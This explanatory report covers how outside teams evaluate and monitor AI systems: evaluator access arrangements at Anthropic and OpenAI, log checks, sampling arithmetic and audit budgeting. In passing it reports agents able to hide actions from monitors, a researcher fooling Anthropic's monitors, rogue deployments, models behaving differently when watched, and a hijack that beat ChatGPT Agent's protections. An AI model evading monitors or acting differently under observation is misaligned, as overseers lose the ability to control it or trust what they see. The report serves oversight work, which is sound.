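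OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how further analysis changed the assessment of two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. Its team then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and got through OpenAI's protections about half the time. An attacker could have used this to control the computer systems the agent could reach.

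Limited computing power restricts a team in a similar way. If each run cost, say, two dollars, the 30,000 runs in the refund example would cost 60,000 dollars. A company that caps the number of runs can therefore unintentionally keep the team from finding a rare behaviour, even if it never denies the team access.

### Three access levels

The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues tried to define it by separating access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, then combining these into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

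| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, raw reasoning, safety filters switched on or off | Training on the team's own data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and other internals, training towards a goal the team sets, full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, the company's statements about its own tests, how its filters work and perform | Tool settings, detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Detailed make-up of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
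| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The paper argues that AL1 is the minimum under the Code and that companies could already offer AL2 without much risk to security. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave testers too little time to meet even AL1. Rating each aspect of access separately is more informative than giving an arrangement one overall level, since a company may share many documents but allow few days for testing. Extra access of one kind often can't make up for a lack of another, as when a team receives a thousand documents but has only three days to use them.

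The taxonomy was made for pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities, and it has no category for interviews, internal messages or logs of real use. A team that monitors a running system needs all three, so its contract should list them separately.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the AL1 column for the model fairly well. METR wrote that OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model as an agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire METR had used for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

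### What four developers gave METR

For that report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. Under the taxonomy, this was black-box access, but its three levels don't cover the information on internal use and monitoring, which METR needed to judge whether an agent could misbehave without being caught.

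From this evidence, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but couldn't make it very robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR had more evidence about safeguards at Anthropic, where it had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring, than at the other three companies, where it had no comparable exercise to draw on.

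METR also let each company withdraw from the pilot without public disclosure until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR disclosed this option and probably had to offer it to get four competitors to take part.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, which a Reuters report carried by NDTV describes:

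- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is in this tier.

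The METR team can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says it wants to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. That is reasonable for a probation period, but until it ends, a first-tier evaluator's silence does not show that it found no problems. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review, but a fixed date would be better.

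Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Without customer data, it can't check for itself how often people misuse Claude or how often Claude fails its users, so it has to rely on Anthropic's figures. The exclusion of privileged information could matter most after an incident, because if Anthropic's lawyers run the inquiry, METR may be unable to read the frankest account of what went wrong.

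A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and monitors that read the written reasoning would then catch less. Because the architecture is kept secret from METR, it might notice the drop without being able to find the cause. Withholding the architecture probably also rules out full white-box access, because anyone who can read all of a model's activations can work out a good deal about its design.

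### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI gives each assessor what OpenAI considers necessary for that assessment. UA.News reports that Apollo's team will receive the training code and datasets relevant to subversion, as well as records of reinforcement learning runs that include the rewards and any available reasoning, and that it can query intermediate checkpoints. According to the OpenAI post that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will get checkpoints, monitoring records, and records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, all from a single training run. Under the taxonomy, Apollo has black-box access to the models, but its information about training comes close to AL3. Apollo's four months are about four times as long as the 20 business days in the Code.

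Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It also decides which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee brings the team confidential information about its research, Apollo must break off the conversation and go through OpenAI, according to TecnoAndroid. Apollo can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce is also limited to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, Mother Jones reports.

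Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to back out of quietly. Apollo had also wanted more access, and argues that a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including to any data and logs that a developer might prefer to hide.

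OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

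Ahmad has a point, since few outsiders have ever seen the training records of an unreleased model. But the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, and the difference affects even the narrow questions OpenAI chose. For example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose an engineer outside the approved group sees her coding agent switch off a log and mentions it to two colleagues on Slack. If OpenAI's monitors missed the event, Apollo probably won't hear of it. The lack of an agreed standard doesn't excuse the limited access, because METR had proposed one in October. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

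### Why companies hold back, and what their precautions cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Evaluators could pass trade secrets to a rival, and developers have promised their customers privacy. Deep access can also help someone steal the model, since its word probabilities alone can reveal parts of its design. An evaluator given a version that no longer refuses harmful requests could misuse it.

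Tests outside the company can also go wrong without bad intent. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Some such tests deliberately use lowered safeguards. This is a reason to run risky tests on the developer's premises rather than refuse them, although OpenAI's own containment had failed in July.

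Companies can reduce most of these risks, but nearly every precaution also reduces what the team can cover. Requiring the team to use company devices probably reduces coverage the least. In a pilot at OpenAI in the summer, the outside researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under this arrangement, a team can't study transcripts at its own office, and it can try its own tools on them only if the company installs those tools. More days on site can mostly make up for this.

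A team that must be escorted can work only when an escort is free, and employees may be less frank with a colleague listening. The company also learns which records the team is reading, and can infer what the team suspects. According to The Indian Express, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having their staff observe embedded teams at work. An automatic record of the files each evaluator opens would protect secrets almost as well, but the company should consult it only when it suspects a leak. Interviews with employees should take place without an observer.

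Evaluators take their own precautions. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", so that colleagues don't learn whose model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model or see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room display or a bet on a prediction market. These measures let a small organisation work for several rivals at once. But like the barrier around METR's team at Anthropic, they also prevent colleagues from sharing findings, even if two companies' models show the same odd behaviour.

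A ban on working inside two developers at once, which was also under discussion, would make it even harder to check whether a problem found at one developer also occurs at another. A researcher who had seen the notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for its successors couldn't check for the same behaviour at Anthropic until her placement ended. The ban seems acceptable for individuals, because they can't forget what they learned at one developer when they move to another. But applying it to organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are too few qualified evaluators for that. The contracts should also allow teams to exchange short descriptions of the failures they find, without the technical details of the models involved.

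The developer can keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers and let the monitoring team run approved tools on them remotely. This reduces the risk of theft, but the team can do only what the tools permit. Customer data calls for a similar compromise. The team writes a search, and the developer's staff run it and return counts and anonymised examples. The team never sees customers' names, but it also can't see what the search missed. A hospital or bank is better placed than Anthropic to give a team access, because it holds its own customers' records and can share them under the confidentiality rules that already bind its staff and contractors.

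## How an external team monitors a running system

The bank's external team can read customers' records, so it can trace a single refund from when the agent makes it until someone finds out what went wrong. A team inside a developer would trace a coding agent's work through the same steps.

### One refund, from action to cause

At 23:14 the agent reads a complaint about a 60-dollar charge and orders a refund. The payment software doesn't respond in time, so the agent orders the refund again, gets a confirmation and closes the case. Both refunds have gone through, and the customer has received 120 dollars.

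The bank's software writes these steps to a log. A useful entry gives the time, the account, the tool, the amount, the software's response, and the versions of the model and its instructions. It also includes the agent's written reasoning, if the developer releases it. The external team reads the entries itself but didn't build the logging software, so at first it has to rely on the bank's assurance that nothing is missing. Anything the software doesn't record is lost, so if the log leaves out the timeout, the team will see two refunds without knowing why the agent made the second.

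An automated monitor then scores the session. It may be a rule that flags two refunds to one account on the same day, or another AI model that reads the whole transcript and rates how suspicious it is. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents only after they have acted. With a monitor like that, the bank would have lost its 60 dollars before anyone saw the score.

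Outsiders can do much of this step themselves. They can run their own monitor on the same sessions, or insert made-up bad sessions and count how many the bank's monitor flags. Transluce, for example, may use some of its own tools and tests on the models OpenAI shows it. A team that receives only the flagged sessions has to trust that the monitor was right about the rest, which make up nearly all sessions.

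That trust can be misplaced. In their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reading alerts would not have revealed it, because unmonitored actions produce no alerts. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

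If the monitor flags the refund, a bank employee opens the session, compares it with the ledger and decides whether the agent made a mistake. The external team rechecks a random sample of the sessions she reviewed, including ones she cleared, and accepts her decisions on the rest. Both the employee and the external team may lack context. For example, a reviewer who reads only the agent's transcript would count the three legitimate double refunds as mistakes.

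The employee then opens a case, a file that collects the evidence and records how serious the problem is. She searches for similar sessions and finds the other refunds from that night. The external team should be able to open cases too. Otherwise it has to trust the bank's judgement of what deserves one, and the bank can keep an awkward finding from becoming a case by calling it minor.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how they are defined. OpenAI said its monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and no real conversation had reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 reached a moderate level, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The two counts may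 cover different systems, periods and kinds of event, so they don't necessarily conflict. An external team should get the definitions of severity in writing before it counts incidents.

Finding the cause of an incident takes the most access. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. At the bank, the transcripts point to timeouts, and an engineer mentions that the bank shortened the time limit the week before. Only the developer can say whether training rewarded the model for closing cases quickly. If the developer won't say, the bank can block double refunds but won't know what else the same tendency might cause. Apollo's team at OpenAI will have training records for this step, but only limited access to staff.

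### Checking that the log is complete

The most convincing check compares the log with a record that a different system keeps. If the ledger shows 12,400 refunds by the agent in a month and the log shows 12,391, the bank must explain why nine are missing from the log. A coding agent has no ledger, but the team can compare its log with the company's server records of changed files and the developer's count of the tokens the model produces. If the developer counts 5 billion tokens and the stored transcripts contain 4.6 billion, 8 percent of the model's output is missing from the transcripts.

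Anthropic made a similar comparison in its research on Claude Code, its coding agent. A model read the transcripts and labelled each session by type of work, and Anthropic compared the labels with telemetry, the technical data its software records automatically for every session. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This comparison tested the labels rather than the completeness of the log, but it was informative for the same reason: the telemetry didn't depend on the model's reading of the transcript.

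The team can also test the log with events it creates itself. It files 300 complaints from test accounts at random times and checks a week later whether they all appear in the log. If the log were losing 1 percent of sessions at random, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 300 was missing.

To detect later tampering, the logging software can give each entry a fingerprint, a short code it calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The team should keep its own copy of the latest fingerprint each day, because otherwise the bank could recalculate the whole chain unnoticed. Fingerprints can't reveal events that were never logged, so the team still needs the ledger and the test complaints.

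### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A team may test one version of a model while customers use another. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the final checkpoint through an API, a connection to OpenAI's servers. An API doesn't prove which weights produced the answers, so METR presumably relied on OpenAI to confirm which checkpoint it was testing. Results from an early checkpoint may no longer hold at launch, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

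Fingerprints can also help confirm that the production system uses the weights the team tested. The developer can calculate one fingerprint for the tested weights and one for the weights on its production servers, and the two should match. An embedded evaluator can watch the calculation or do it herself, while a remote team has to trust the developer's result.

Hardware may eventually reduce the need for trust. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a proposed open standard for hardware-backed records of what software ran, which policies applied and which tools an agent used. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, and its claims come from a press release. Even if TRACE works as promised, proving that the approved agent ran would not show that it behaved well.

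A cruder check needs no help from the developer's engineers. Each week the team sends the same 200 prompts to the tested copy and to the live system. Individual answers vary from run to run, so the team compares overall patterns. If the tested copy refuses 30 of the prompts and the live system refuses 60, something has changed. The check will probably miss small changes.

The system around the model can also change while the weights stay the same. At the bank, for example, the shorter time limit made double refunds more common.

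Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration and its behaviour through the API. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. The bank's team might write that the agent repeats a payment once in every 10,000 timeouts, with this model version and a limit of 30 seconds. If the bank then cuts the limit to ten seconds, the finding expires and the team repeats the test.

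External monitoring still requires some trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Studying conversations without reading them

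METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, and most developers would hesitate to show outsiders their customers' chats. As a compromise, in spring 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of how people use Claude without reading any conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

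The researchers wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Claude read each conversation and answered the questions. A tool called Anthropic Insights counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and grouped similar answers to open questions into clusters. It dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received only counts and Claude's short descriptions of the clusters.

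Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before handing it over. The contracts let Anthropic object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or research accuracy, but not because a finding was embarrassing.

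Stanford's group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction while Claude assisted. In Oxford's early results, people pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed and were more positive when it was warm. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. That estimate depends on Claude's guesses of how long tasks would have taken without AI, though METR found that such guesses correlated with known times from an earlier study.

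These findings concern ordinary use, which the tool handles fairly well. It would be much worse at finding rare and serious failures. A failure that occurs in only a handful of conversations forms a cluster smaller than the minimum size, so the tool drops it or merges it with others. The tool also exaggerates small problems, because its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic warns that it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

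The answers depend heavily on how a question is worded, and nobody could check them against the conversations. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could practise only on WildChat, and people use Claude differently from how they use the chatbot in that dataset. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic had once checked the tool by hand and found that about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster, but that check covered topics, not judgements of how the model behaved.

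The sample excluded Anthropic's business customers and all Claude API users, so a refund agent at a bank would not have appeared. Anthropic also redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each group's clusters. It says it redacted only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and it told the researchers why each time. Such redaction is sensible for published data, but a safety team would want to see those clusters first.

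Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic gave them and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will protect users better but hide even more of the rare events. An external team that looks for serious failures will therefore need a different arrangement, such as permission to read the few conversations that a monitor flags, with names removed.

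### How many sessions a team must read

Suppose a share *p* of all sessions contains a serious failure. A randomly chosen session is then free of it with probability 1 - *p*, and *n* independently chosen sessions are all free of it with probability (1 - *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs in a small fraction *p* of sessions, the team needs about 3/*p* sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure in one session per thousand, that is about 3,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, they would take 500 hours, or a month's work for three people. A failure in one session per million would require about 3 million sessions, or a year's work for 250 people.

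A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot, has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one such failure. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every failure she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the team has to read twice as many sessions.

To find rare failures, the team needs a monitor that checks every session and passes a small number to people for review. Reading sessions at random is still worth some of the team's time, because it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has built a monitor for.

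### Why rare failures need many reviewers

A hypothetical operator has 10 million sessions a month, of which 10 are serious. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, producing 9 true flags and about 10,000 false ones a month. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing them takes about 1,670 hours, the work of ten full-time reviewers.

Each reviewer reads about 1,000 flags a month and on average finds slightly less than one real case. Few people stay attentive under those conditions, so the reviewers will probably miss some of the nine real cases. A better catch rate would hardly change the workload, but halving the false flags would reduce the number of reviewers needed by five.

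A second filter can do much of that work. It might be a slower and more expensive model that reads only the flagged sessions, along with the account history. The savings depend on how much its mistakes differ from the first monitor's:

| Arrangement | Serious sessions that reach a person | False flags | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 1,670 |
| With a second filter that removes 95% of false flags and 10% of true ones | About 8 of 10 | 500 | 85 |
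| With a second filter much like the first, which removes half of the false flags and no true ones | 9 of 10 | 5,000 | 835 |

The more effective filter reduces the work from ten reviewers to about half of one, but it misses roughly one more case a month. The bank should accept that if the missed case could be a double refund, but the operator should pay for more reviewers if it could be an agent that copies itself to an outside server.

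The operator will also struggle to notice real cases that the second filter discards. The filter removes about 9,500 flags a month, of which on average one is real. If the external team reads 200 of them at random, it has about a 2 percent chance of finding that one. A better method is for the team to insert 100 made-up serious sessions and count how many reach a reviewer. If 81 do, the true share for sessions like these is probably between about 72 and 88 percent. The team has to count at the end of the process because the second filter may drop sessions that the first monitor flagged. The test covers only the kinds of failure the team can think of, and real failures may look nothing like them.

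OpenAI's figures suggest a much lighter workload. About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months is 200 a month, or about 33 hours of reading a month at ten minutes each. The agents may have rarely misbehaved, or the monitor may have been set to flag very little, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts alone. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction its employees reported separately. That is mildly encouraging, but employees report the problems they notice, which are likely to be obvious ones that a monitor should find easily.

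The operator's staff should review flagged sessions, because an external team of six can't supply the ten reviewers needed. The external team should plant test cases, recheck a sample of the staff's decisions, and spend the rest of its time on sessions nobody flagged. It should spend more hours on riskier systems.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula treats sessions as independent, but failures often cluster. At 10 million sessions a month, a failure rate of one per million sessions means 120 failures a year, and all 120 could fall on one night in March after a faulty software update. A team that read only February's sessions would find none, however many it read. The team should therefore spread its reading over the whole year and read more after every update.

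Clustering also makes the monitor's 90 percent catch rate less reassuring. Failures with the same cause probably look alike, so the monitor will tend to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. It could average 90 percent by catching every failure for nine months and missing every failure in the tenth. But a team that finds one failure from a cluster can usually find the rest with a search, as the bank did with its forty refunds.

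When agents work together, a person who reads one agent's session may see only a harmless piece of a larger plan, so the team should also group sessions by task, account and time. In its August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR examined how the agents collaborated as well as how they behaved and reasoned.

Some harms leave no trace in the log. If the agent politely rejects a valid complaint and the customer gives up, the transcript looks like hundreds of correct rejections. For someone reading logs, *p* is then zero, and increasing *n* does not help. The team has to find evidence outside the log, for example by calling 200 customers whose complaints the agent rejected and checking their card statements.

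The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is watched. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If an agent behaves well because it recognises the monitoring, the failure rate in monitored sessions is a poor guide to the rate in unmonitored ones, and a larger sample of monitored sessions doesn't fix this. An operator that monitors every session in the same way avoids this problem as long as it keeps the monitoring on. Partial monitoring is more dangerous when the team assumes that a reassuring failure rate in the monitored sessions also holds for the rest.

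## How much coverage a given level of risk calls for

An external team has limited time, and the systems it could monitor differ enormously in how much damage they could do. It needs at least a rough estimate of each system's risk before deciding how to divide its time.

### What makes a system risky

Five inputs matter most: what the system is capable of, how freely it can act, how many users and other systems it reaches, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and how well the safeguards work. The bank's refund agent and a coding agent inside an AI developer differ on all five. The details here are invented but realistic:

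| Input | Refund agent at a bank | Coding agent inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reads complaints and issues refunds | Writes software and finds security flaws |
| Freedom to act | Needs a clerk's approval above 1,000 dollars | Runs commands on company servers, often unattended |
| Users and connected systems | 50,000 tasks a day, one payment system | Thousands of engineers, most of the company's code |
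| Severity and reversibility | The bank can reclaim most wrong refunds | Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model |
| Safeguards | A daily comparison with the ledger | A monitor that reads sessions afterwards |

These inputs roughly multiply. If the refund agent makes one mistake in 10,000 tasks, it makes five a day. If each mistake is a 60-dollar refund and the ledger check recovers 90 percent of the money, the bank loses 30 dollars a day, or about 11,000 dollars a year. For the coding agent, suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year of a disaster that costs 10 billion dollars. The expected loss is then 10 million dollars a year. Nobody knows the real probability, but even if this guess is ten times too high, the coding agent's expected loss is still about 90 times the refund agent's.

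A safeguard that stops 99 percent of mistakes instead of 90 percent reduces the risk as much as cutting the number of tasks by nine-tenths. Operators can easily overstate how well their safeguards work, so the team should use a rate it has measured itself, for instance by planting test cases.

The same safeguard can also be strong against one model and weak against another. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The monitors therefore probably work against current models, which have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, but may not work against later ones.

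The risk estimate should determine how much staff time the team spends, how much access it gets, how often it checks the model and how fast it responds. These four depend on different inputs. Staff time should grow with total expected harm. Access should grow with the model's capability, because a team studying a model that can recognise tests will need the model's raw reasoning and training records.

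How quickly the team must respond depends mostly on whether someone can undo the harm. A bank can correct a wrong refund a week later, but if an agent copies itself to an outside server, a response the next morning is too late. No external team can promise to respond within seconds, so the operator needs an automatic block for such cases. The team's job is to test that block.

How often the team reviews something should depend on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews once or twice a year for areas that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They also suggest a separate review after a training run, a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks of the system's settings and behaviour.

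### From self-reporting to staff on site

An operator can increase the team's presence in steps, and each step normally includes the work of the ones before it. The numbers of days are illustrative:

| Presence | What the outsiders do | Example | Outside staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Read the operator's reports and investigate only after an incident | A library chatbot that answers questions about opening hours | 0 to 2 |
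| Periodic review | Read documents, sample logs and interview staff once or twice a year | The bank's refund agent | 20 |
| Remote monitoring | Receive logs continuously, plant test cases and call the operator when something looks wrong | A hospital model that decides which scans a radiologist reads first | 200 |
| Staff on site | Work in internal systems, question engineers and attack the safeguards from inside | Coding agents inside a frontier developer | 1,300 (six people) |

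The hospital model can do irreversible harm within hours, because a patient with a brain haemorrhage may wait behind forty healthy ones. Remote monitoring may still be enough, because the scans, waiting times and radiologists' findings are all in the hospital's computers, and the team can see from its own office when urgent scans are waiting too long. A team should move on site when most of the evidence is what employees know but haven't recorded, or is in systems that the company won't open to anyone outside the building.

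The steps can also be combined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a periodic review of four companies, and METR considers this kind of review much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at release. But the report's best evidence about monitoring came from the one researcher who worked inside Anthropic. A company that can't host a permanent team could still host a visitor for three weeks a year.

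### How much confidence an assessment justifies

A team can sit in the company's office for months and still depend on what managers tell it. Brundage and colleagues therefore classify assessments by how much confidence they justify, in four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Evidence | Would probably find | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in the documents | Practice that differs from the documents, anything the company hides |
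| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews | Sloppy safety work, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
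| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The level describes confidence, not safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best one at the time. They don't assign AAL-3 or AAL-4 to anyone, but they suggest that the United States and China may eventually need AAL-4 to check that both are keeping to shared safety standards.

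They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 assessment $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is little money for a frontier developer, so the shortage of qualified people and the companies' secrecy are probably bigger obstacles.

METR's placement at Anthropic looks like an AAL-2 audit, though it could last as long as an AAL-3 one. It falls short of AAL-3 because an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything, and Anthropic withholds the model's architecture and some records. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI also matches AAL-2 in its length and in the training records Apollo receives, but it covers only four claims, so a good result would be little evidence about the rest of OpenAI.

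### Company size as a legal trigger

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have annual audits from 2028. California's SB 53 combines the same revenue threshold with one for computing power, but it requires those developers to publish a safety framework rather than hire an auditor. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold and presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

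Revenue is a useful criterion because companies already report it, accountants check it, and it is hard to dispute. Companies that earn more also tend to have more users and more computing power. They can also afford the audit. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up.

Revenue, though, is a poor measure of risk. A laboratory with investors and no product could train a very dangerous model, use it internally and earn nothing. Another could let anyone download its model for free. Revenue also lags behind capability, because customers pay for a model only after the developer has built it and perhaps used it internally for months. A company with 5 billion dollars in revenue isn't ten times as dangerous as one with 500 million if they use equally capable models in the same way.

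Computing power has its own weakness as a measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. OpenAI has proposed that developers compare *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but points out that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare because models split up text differently. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Under a legal trigger based on perplexity, the two would have counted as almost equal, even though models had learned in between to reason at length and act as agents.

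Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who can be made to pay for an audit, but the depth of the audit should depend on what the company's best model can do, released or not, and on how freely its agents act. The Brundage definition of an advanced developer comes closer to this than revenue does, though someone would have to decide which model is the best and how many months behind it the others are.

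### How to divide a fixed number of days

Suppose an external team has 100 working days to monitor three systems, which would cause 1, 10 and 100 units of harm if unmonitored. Splitting the days equally or in proportion to the risk would be a mistake, though most people would do one or the other.

The American mathematician Bernard Koopman studied a similar problem when he worked for the US Navy on the search for submarines in the Second World War. He asked how a searcher should divide a limited effort among several areas. In his model of a random search, each additional hour in an area finds less than the one before, because the searcher increasingly covers the same ground. Applied to monitoring, a system that would cause harm *h* if nobody watched it still causes this much undetected harm after *e* days of work:

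*h* · exp(-*e*/*c*)

Here *c* measures how hard the problems are to find. After *c* days, about 37 percent of the harm remains undetected, and after 2*c* days about 14 percent.

The team should always spend its next day where it removes the most harm. For a given system, that amount is about *h* · exp(-*e*/*c*)/*c*, which is the harm still undetected divided by *c*. If one system has more undetected harm left than another, and *c* is the same for both, moving a little time to it reduces the total. The team can stop moving time once every system it watches has the same amount of undetected harm left. Call that amount *m*. Setting *h* · exp(-*e*/*c*) equal to *m* and solving for *e* gives

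*e* = *c* · ln(*h*/*m*)

If the answer is negative, the system already causes less harm than *m*, and the team should spend no time on it. The team then chooses *m* so that the days add up to its budget. With *c* = 10 and 100 days, *m* is about 0.36:

| How the team splits 100 days | Risk 1 | Risk 10 | Risk 100 | Undetected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 10 | 33 | 56 | 1.07 |
| Equal shares | 33 | 33 | 33 | 3.96 |
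| In proportion to risk | 1 | 9 | 90 | 4.99 |

Splitting the team's time in proportion to risk works even worse than splitting it equally. The team finds almost nothing in its last weeks on the riskiest system, while it has barely looked at the medium-risk one.

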